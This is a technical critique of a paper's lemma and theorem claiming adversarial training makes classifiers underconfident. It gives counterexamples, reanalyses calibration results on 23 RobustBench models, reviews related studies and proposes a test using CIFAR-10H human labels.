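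This fits the conflict graph of Bhagoji and colleagues, where the attacker's budget adds conflicts only between distinct inputs.

We can also hold the altered inputs fixed, as training does during an update. The attack moves the A copies of the input to one point and the B copies to another. While those points stay fixed, a flexible classifier can answer A at the first and B at the second, for a loss of zero. The attacker would then move the copies again. Still, according to Lemma IV.2, its formula minimises the loss on the altered data, and that is false for a fixed set of altered data.

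| What stays fixed | What the trainer can change | Best α | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack strength of 0.1 against each label | The output α | 0.66 | 0.834 |
| Budget of 0.5 | The threshold θ | 0.749 | 0.841 |
| Budget, with no other input nearby | The output at every point | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| The two altered inputs | The output at every point | Any | 0 |

All four rows describe an input with z = 0.7. The second premise is about the classifier under a fixed budget, so the middle two rows are closest to what Ledda and colleagues need, but their formula matches neither row.

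### Labels on altered inputs

The proof also assumes that an altered input has the same label probability as the original. It weights the first term of the loss by the probability of A at the altered input and sets this probability equal to z. Taken literally, this assumption is doubtful. If people read a character as a 5 seven times in ten, they might do so only half the time after an attacker changes a few strokes.

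An attack can change the true label probabilities of an input, but the trainer keeps the label assigned to the original. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that whenever this mismatch occurs, the training set contains some wrong labels, known as label noise.

The loss formula still holds despite this, because the trainer uses the original labels in the proportions z and 1 − z. Without an attacker, α = z correctly describes the input, but under attack it reflects the proportions of the labels the trainer supplies, which may no longer be right for the altered inputs the classifier learns from.

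### Inputs that affect each other

For the second lemma, Ledda and colleagues again sort the data into groups of identical inputs and minimise the loss in each group. A flexible classifier can treat the groups separately when there is no attacker, but it can't always do so when there is one, because the attacker may be able to move inputs from different groups to the same point.

The lemma is therefore of very little use when the classifier is flexible. The trainer can treat an input separately only if it has no neighbours of another class within reach, and the best attack strength against such an input is zero. A network of limited size has a similar problem, because its inputs share the same parameters.

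An example of the second case has 26 inputs and a budget of 1.2. Seven As and three Bs lie at 0, nine As lie at −2, and seven Bs lie at 2.

- The attacker can bring the seven As from 0 together with the seven Bs from 2. The best compromise gives each of them a probability of 1/2.
- The attacker can also bring the three Bs from 0 together with the nine As from −2. The best compromise gives the Bs 1/4 and the As 3/4.

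So under the worst attacks, the inputs at 0 keep a probability of 0.5 if they are As and 0.25 if they are Bs. The lemma would split the same total of 0.75 in the ratio 7 to 3, giving 0.525 and 0.225. That would reduce the average loss on the ten inputs at 0 from 0.901 to 0.899 but raise the total loss over all 26 inputs, mainly because the loss on the Bs at 2 would increase.

The example also shows that the output on the unaltered input isn't uniquely determined. Bhagoji and colleagues' method for building an optimal classifier gives A a probability of 1/2 at the point 0. García Trillos and García Trillos derive a different formula that works for any number of classes. When the budget is fixed, the formula finds each class's highest guaranteed probability among the inputs that the attacker could have moved to a point, then scales these values to add up to 1. At the point 0, the highest guaranteed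 probabilities are 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B, so the classifier outputs 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

Both classifiers have the lowest possible worst-case loss. In the first, the attack strength at 0 is zero against A and 0.25 against B. In the second, it is 0.167 against A and 0.083 against B. García Trillos and García Trillos point out that the optimal classifier need not be unique under a fixed budget, but their reason concerns points the attacker can't reach. The two classifiers here differ at the input itself. The worst-case loss depends on the lowest probability the attacker can cause, and the output before the attack can vary without changing that loss.

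### Unequal strengths

We often cannot use the larger strength for both labels, even as a precaution. Suppose the classifier gives A a probability of 0.95 and an attack lowers this to 0.65, so β_A is 0.3. The probability of B is 0.05, so no attack can lower it by 0.3. If we set both strengths to 0.3, the loss formula contains the logarithm of a negative number.

The same derivation works with separate strengths. The two attacks leave 1 − β_A − β_B to divide between the labels, and the best division is again in the proportion z to 1 − z. This gives

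α = β_A + z(1 − β_A − β_B)

and an average loss of H(z) − ln(1 − β_A − β_B). When the strengths are equal, this is the original lemma.

The result can be very different when the strengths against the two labels differ. For a fairly clear image with z = 0.99, a strength of 0.3 against both labels gives α = 0.696. If the strength is 0.3 against A but only 0.005 against B, α is 0.988. Nearly all of the drop from 0.99 to 0.696 comes from assuming the attacker could take 0.3 from a label that almost never occurs.

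The output can also rise above z, which happens whenever β_A(1 − z) is larger than β_B z. At z = 0.7, this requires the attack on A to be more than 7/3 times as strong as the attack on B. With strengths of 0.1 for A and 0.02 for B, the best output is 0.716, while the original lemma gives 0.66.

The larger strength, β, gives a valid upper limit on the loss if it is below 0.5. Since β_A + β_B is at most 2β, the loss at the true balance point can't be higher than H(z) − ln(1 − 2β). The simplification is therefore safe for the upper limit but not for the formula for α, which Ledda and colleagues use to prove their theorem about underconfidence.

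### Inputs with only one label

Lemma IV.2 fails when the label is certain (z = 1). It gives α = 1 − β, so an attack strength of β = 0.1 gives an output of α = 0.9. The attack lowers this output to 0.8, for a loss of 0.223. An output of 1 would fall only to 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. With z = 1 and β fixed, raising α always lowers the loss, so the best output is 1.

The formula fails when z = 1 because the second term of the loss disappears, and only that term keeps α below 1 − β. There are no Bs in this case, so reserving probability for them does not reduce the classifier's loss.

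Even a very small amount of doubt restores the term in full. If one input in a thousand is a B, the lemma gives α = 0.899, because an attacker who always takes 0.1 from B would otherwise leave it with a probability of zero or less, and the loss on that single B would be infinite. However, an attack can't take more from B than B has. If the strength against B is zero and the strength against A is still 0.1, the best output is 0.9991, slightly above z.

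The formula doesn't cover the case where z is 1, which includes nearly every image in a data set like CIFAR-10. The lemma groups the data by identical inputs, and nearly every image in a real training set occurs only once, so z is 1 within its group. A network also learns from similar images, and what it learns may amount to some doubt about the label, but the lemma's grouping doesn't take this into account.

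### What survives

A more general statement doesn't require an equilibrium. Let a be the lowest probability of A that the attacker can reach within the budget, and b the lowest probability of B. The highest probability of A within the budget is then 1 − b. The spread S is the highest probability of A minus the lowest. It equals β_A + β_B, and a + b = 1 − S.

Let r = a/(a + b) be label A's share of what is left after the attacks. For every two-class classifier, the worst-case loss on the input is

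H(z) + D − ln(1 − S), where D = z ln(z/r) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − r))

The first term measures how unpredictable the label is. D is a standard measure of how far r is from z. It is never negative, and is zero when the classifier divides the remaining probability in the right proportion. The last term is the penalty for letting the attacker move the output.

In the worked case, where β is 0.1 against each label, the spread is 0.2. At α = 0.7, the three terms are 0.611, 0.006 and 0.223, which add up to 0.840. Moving α to 0.66 removes the 0.006, which is all the balance in Lemma IV.2 achieves. The 0.223 remains until something reduces the spread.

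This formula doesn't include the output on the unaltered input or require any strength to stay fixed. At z = 1, D is −ln r, so the formula also covers inputs with only one label. It confirms that no classifier can have a loss below H(z) on the input, and that only a classifier with no spread can reach H(z).

It also shows that a ceiling on the attacker's loss requires both that the classifier divide the remaining probability in the proportion z to 1 − z and that the spread be at most S. The attacker then can't push A below z(1 − S) or B below (1 − z)(1 − S). The balance between the labels gives the first condition, but the limit on the spread has to come from elsewhere, such as a proof that the network's output can't change by more than a certain amount within the budget. For example, if A's probability can't move by more than 0.1 in either direction, then S is at most 0.2, and for z = 0.7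 the ceilings are 0.580 for A and 1.427 for B.

The term −ln(1 − S) grows with the spread, so adversarial training, which lowers the worst-case loss, favors a flatter output around each input. How flat the output becomes depends on the data, the network and the training procedure. A large spread can remain if the network can't reduce it on some inputs without increasing the loss on others.

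## Predicted and measured confidence of robust classifiers

Adversarial training favours a flatter output around each input, and it might also make a network less confident on unattacked inputs. Ledda and colleagues derive this prediction from their formula for the best output under attack, then test it on 23 published models.

### Entropy, calibration and the uncertainty span

The entropy formula used earlier for an unpredictable label also measures how uncertain a classifier's output is. For any number of classes it is

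H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability given to class c. It is highest when all classes get the same probability, and that maximum is 0.693 for two classes, 2.303 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.908 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, it is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 80%. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence predicts, and an underconfident one is right more often.

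The uncertainty span of an input is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can produce within the budget. Suppose an attacker can move the earlier classifier's probability of 0.66 for class A by 0.1 in either direction. The entropy is 0.641 before the attack, 0.686 at a probability of 0.56 and 0.551 at 0.76, so the span is 0.135. Ledda and colleagues introduced this measure because earlier papers had proposed many attacks on uncertainty with different goals, and all of them move the entropy within this range.

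### Theorem IV.1 and a counterexample

Theorem IV.1 compares a classifier from standard training with one from adversarial training on the same data. For every input x and any attack strength β of zero or more,

H(standard output at x) ≤ H(adversarially trained output at x)

The proof is short. Rearranging the formula for the best output under attack gives

α − 1/2 = (1 − 2β)(z − 1/2)

Standard training leads to an output of z. The attack multiplies this output's distance from one half by 1 − 2β, so an output of 0.7 becomes 0.66 when β is 0.1. Entropy rises as a probability approaches one half, which proves the theorem for attack strengths below one half.

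The result depends on using the same attack strength against both labels. Suppose z = 0.7, and the attacker can lower the probability of A by 0.2 and the probability of B by 0.05. The best output for A is then 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.725. The attacks leave A with 0.525 and B with 0.225, which is the required ratio of 7 to 3.

| Output α | Entropy before attack | Average loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
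| 0.62 (formula with β = 0.2 for both labels) | 0.664 | 0.940 |
| 0.70 (standard training) | 0.611 | 0.901 |
| 0.725 (true optimum) | 0.588 | 0.899 |

Adversarial training therefore makes this classifier more confident, which contradicts the theorem. Using the larger strength for both labels, as Ledda and colleagues do, gives the worst of the three outputs.

Unequal strengths aren't unusual. In the earlier threshold classifier, the same shift in score took more probability from the likelier label than from the other. But the ratio of the two reductions was less than the 7/3 required for the formula to give an output above z when z = 0.7.

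### From high entropy to resistance

Ledda and colleagues use the theorem to explain why adversarial training should also protect against attacks on uncertainty. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary. A classifier that keeps attackers from moving an input across the boundary therefore also keeps them from raising entropy to its maximum.

This argument is weaker with ten classes, where an output can be very uncertain without being close to changing label. If the top class has a probability of 0.28 and the other nine have 0.08 each, the entropy is 2.175, or 94% of the maximum, but the top class still leads each of the others by 0.20.

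For attacks that lower uncertainty, they argue that a robust model starts from a higher entropy, so the attacker must lower it further to reach any given low value. This argument holds if the attacker can move the entropy equally far in both models. The theorem doesn't establish this condition, since it concerns only the starting entropy.

### The experiment on 23 models

Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 models (C1 to C15) and 8 ImageNet models (I1 to I8) from RobustBench. They attacked 8,000 randomly chosen test images from each data set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. One attack raised the probability of the class the model had already chosen, and the other pushed the output towards equal probabilities for all classes. Both ran for 150 steps, by which point the losses had stopped changing.

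Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It ignores the direction of the gap, so Ledda and colleagues made a signed version. They say that positive values mean underconfidence, but their printed formula has the opposite sign. It subtracts the observed accuracy from the expected probability, so an overconfident classifier with 90% confidence and 80% accuracy would score +0.1.

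The results fit the stated interpretation but not the formula. Most of the reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence, lie above the diagonal, so the models are right more often than their confidence implies. The attack that raises confidence also lowers the reported value for all 23 models.

On unattacked images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 of the 8 ImageNet models were underconfident. After the attack that raises confidence, 5 CIFAR-10 models and 4 ImageNet models were overconfident. One model in each group, C10 and I4, was already slightly overconfident before the attack, so the attack turned only seven models from underconfident to overconfident.

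| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Signed error, no attack | Signed error, raised confidence | Mean uncertainty span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.821 |
| C2, ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.335 |
| C10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.73% | 64.20% | −0.01 | −0.05 | 0.149 |
| C11, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.368 |
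| C14, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.920 |
| I1, ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% | 0.06 | −0.20 | 2.272 |
| I8, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 1.348 |

Some of the underconfidence is extreme. C2 has an accuracy of about 0.86, but its signed error of 0.39 implies an average confidence of only about 0.47.

The smallest positive values may overstate underconfidence. The printed formula uses the middle of each bucket as the expected probability, so with ten buckets (the number isn't stated) a confidence of 0.99 would count as 0.95. This can make a very confident model look underconfident by up to 0.05. On unattacked images the lowest positive value is 0.06, so the positive values would still be positive after correcting for this, but I1 might be close to calibrated. After the attack that raises confidence, four models have values between 0.01 and 0.04, so some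 of them may actually have been overconfident.

### Spans and what they track

The mean spans range from 0.149 to 0.920 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.348 to 2.272 on ImageNet. Ledda and colleagues warn that the lowest value, from C10, is unreliable. C10 is a neural ODE, a network that computes its output by solving a differential equation, and such networks are known to have gradients that mislead attack searches. Even AutoAttack overestimates C10's robustness. Its best known robust accuracy comes from a transfer attack, which reuses alterations made against another model. Without C10, the CIFAR-10 range starts at 0.335.

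The remaining spans are 15% to 40% of the maximum entropy on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. Attackers can therefore still change the uncertainty of these models substantially, and the searches may have missed larger changes.

Ledda and colleagues report a slight correlation between robust accuracy and narrow spans. From their table, the rank correlation across the 14 CIFAR-10 models without C10 works out at about 0.44, which could easily be chance with so few models. The rank correlation between narrow spans and underconfidence is about 0.84. C2 is among the least robust models and has the narrowest reliable span, while C14 is much more robust and has the widest.

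Underconfidence and narrow spans go together because shrinking a classifier's scores produces both. Suppose an attacker can move a two-class score between 0.5 and 2.5. The probability of the top class then varies from 0.62 to 0.92, and the entropy span is 0.394 nats. If the designer divides every score by 4, the probability varies only from 0.53 to 0.65 and the span falls to 0.045 nats, but the predictions and the ranking of inputs by uncertainty stay the same. A hospital that sends its most uncertain 5% of cases to a doctor would send the same cases with either set of scores, attacked or not, so the narrower span adds no protection.

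*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* gives an extreme example of this with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Dividing the model's scores by a large number reduced its average confidence to 50.00007% and left its accuracy at 88.96%. Its accuracy under a character-changing attack rose from 20.11% to 32.18% because the attack's search had almost no signal to follow, so the apparent gain in robustness was an illusion.

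Ledda and colleagues also ran a ranking test on a mix of 8,000 ordinary images and 800 images from outside the ten classes. They altered only the outside images, to make them look familiar. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random outside image has higher entropy than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Ledda and colleagues tested six models on outsiders from ten new classes in CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10. Altering these outsiders lowered the AUROC of five models from between 0.816 and 0.836 to between 0.642 and 0.676. C14's AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.348, so it usually scored the altered outsiders as more familiar than real CIFAR-10 images. Ledda and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models, unlike undefended ones, don't break down completely. That seems generous to C14, although its AUROC stayed above 0.9 when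 the outsiders were MNIST digits.

### Other reasons for low confidence

The calibration error has the sign the theorem predicts, but the experiment can't show that the theorem's mechanism produced it. Ledda and colleagues did not measure z or the separate attack strengths, so they couldn't compare any model's output with the formula. They also had no matched models from standard training, although the theorem compares two kinds of training.

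Many of the 23 models also used augmented data or a modified training procedure, and these changes can lower confidence on their own. Label smoothing, for example, replaces a target probability of 1 with a value such as 0.9, and a network that fits those targets will be underconfident even without an attacker.

C1 and I1, the two models trained on only the original images, provide a rough check. Their signed errors, 0.09 and 0.06, are the lowest positive values in their groups (C4 ties with C1). Even if adversarial training alone causes some underconfidence, most of the effect in models like C2 would need another explanation. But C1 and I1 are also among the less robust models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

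### Matched comparisons

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 robust models from RobustBench with a standard model of the same architecture. They trained the standard models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 themselves. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on unaltered images.

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, which differs from the usual definition. A calibrated classifier that always gives its answer a probability of 0.7 would score 0.7 on this measure, although it isn't overconfident. Their result still shows that robust models are less confident when they are wrong, which fits the direction the theorem predicts. They also say that robust models aren't always better calibrated, especially on unaltered data.

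They also report an expected calibration error of 0.67 for standard CIFAR-10 models on unaltered images, against 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 can't be ordinary calibration error for overconfident models. Confidence can't go above 1, so the average confidence of a classifier with 95% accuracy can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.05. These two averages are therefore poor evidence for how much adversarial training changes calibration.

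The standard and robust models were also imperfectly matched. The standard models were trained without external data even when their robust partners used it, and all architectures used the same training recipe. The standard WideResNet-70-16 reached only 87.91% accuracy, below the 91.10% of one of its robust partners.

The robust models were less confident, but on unaltered images their confidence was no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. For a WideResNet-28-10, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.93 after standard training and 0.88 after adversarial training. Under a gradient-based attack, it was 0.28 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one.

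Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the opposite trend with newer architectures. Across 11 pairs of ImageNet models, their combined calibration error was 0.0056 for standard models and 0.0068 for adversarially trained ones, although the difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.2). When they restricted the comparison to three ResNets similar to those in the earlier study, they reproduced its result, with an expected calibration error of 0.2722 for the standard models and 0.0876 for the robust ones. (The combined measure has a much smaller scale.)

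Neither result settles whether the theorem is right, because neither error distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Adversarial training could turn a small overconfidence into a larger underconfidence, which would raise the error and still be consistent with the theorem. The standard ResNets may even have been underconfident. A model with 76% accuracy, like the standard ResNet-50 of Grabinski and colleagues, can be overconfident by at most 0.24 on average, which is less than the error of 0.2722. Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and calibration error across their 326 models.

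The film-review experiments are closer to the theorem in one respect, since they have two classes.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.96% | 97.08% |
| Adversarial, gradient-based (PGD) | 88.24% | 97.56% |
| Adversarial, synonym-based (ASCC) | 87.77% | 97.50% |

Confidence didn't fall, and all three models were overconfident by 8 to 10 points. These results fit the theorem poorly but don't refute it, because these models may have been far from any equilibrium. The adversarial training was fairly weak, raising accuracy under one word-swapping attack only from 20.42% to 26.70% in the better case.

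### Calibration research since 2025

Recent work treats calibration as a separate goal that robust training doesn't guarantee. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* that researchers have rarely addressed underconfidence. They propose an attack that exposes it, and train on both the resulting examples and ordinary adversarial ones to get a model that is robust and calibrated. If robustness unavoidably caused underconfidence, this combination could only partly succeed.

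*CalCErt* (2026) points out that a classifier can stay correct under attack while becoming arbitrarily over- or underconfident. For medical images, it derives guaranteed upper limits on miscalibration in each confidence bucket from a limit on how fast the network's confidence can change with the input. These upper limits hold for every attack within the budget, unlike a span measured by search. The attacker's ceiling in the fourth premise lacked an outside limit of this kind.

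Recent studies also have better controls. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares training methods on CIFAR-10 using one architecture, the same augmentation and three random seeds per method. Basic adversarial training had an AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones of 86.78% on unaltered images and 77.67% under a 20-step attack. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't measure whether confidence is too low overall. *VanillaBench* (2026) pairs robust models with standard ones of the same architecture, and finds that robust ImageNet models are 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. It compares only accuracy, but the same pairs could be used to compare confidence.

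### A sharper test with human labels

None of these studies measures the classifier's output, the label probability z and both attack strengths on the same images. The CIFAR-10H dataset makes this possible. To build it, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*). If 36 of 51 people call a blurry animal a cat and 15 call it a dog, z for cat is about 0.7.

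*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also treated the votes as an approximation of the true label distribution when it compared standard and adversarially trained models at 8/255.

A researcher could stay within the theorem's assumptions by training classifiers on just two classes, such as cats and dogs. They would pair each adversarially trained network with a standard one that had the same architecture, images, augmentation, loss function and schedule, so that only the perturbation budget differed. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show how much the paired networks differ by chance.

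For each test image, the researcher would record the output α, then attack twice to find the lowest probability of cat, a, and the lowest probability of dog, b. The attack strengths are α − a and 1 − α − b. If the balance in the lemma is right, a/(a + b) should equal z. In the counterexample above, 0.525/(0.525 + 0.225) is 0.7, which matches z, even though the equal-strength formula is wrong.

With 51 votes and z = 0.7, the standard error is about 0.064, which is larger than the difference between 0.70 and 0.66. Averaging over images solves this, but selecting images by their observed shares can bias the average. Nearly unanimous images are probably much more common than divided ones, so a group with observed shares near 0.7 will include many whose true share is higher. To avoid this bias, the researcher can choose images using half of the votes and estimate z from the other half. About 40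 images would then reduce the sampling error in the average z to 0.015. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) provides a second set of human label probabilities, CIFAR-10S, which could be used as a cross-check, though it covers fewer images.

The training labels are a bigger difficulty. Each CIFAR-10 training image has one label, and Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on such labels don't reproduce human uncertainty, so even the standard twin would probably fail to match z. One remedy is to train on labels drawn at random from the human votes, so that the trainer knows z by construction. Peterson and colleagues did something similar when they trained networks directly on the vote shares, using 9,000 images at a time and testing on the remaining 1,000. Their networks became much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when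 right.

The most informative images would be those where the attack on the likelier label is much stronger than the attack on the other label. For these images, the formula with separate strengths gives an output above z, but Theorem IV.1 still requires the robust network to be less confident than its twin. If the robust network were more confident on these images and less confident on images where the strengths are equal, that would support the balance and refute the theorem. If it were less confident on both, something other than the balance would have to be lowering its confidence.
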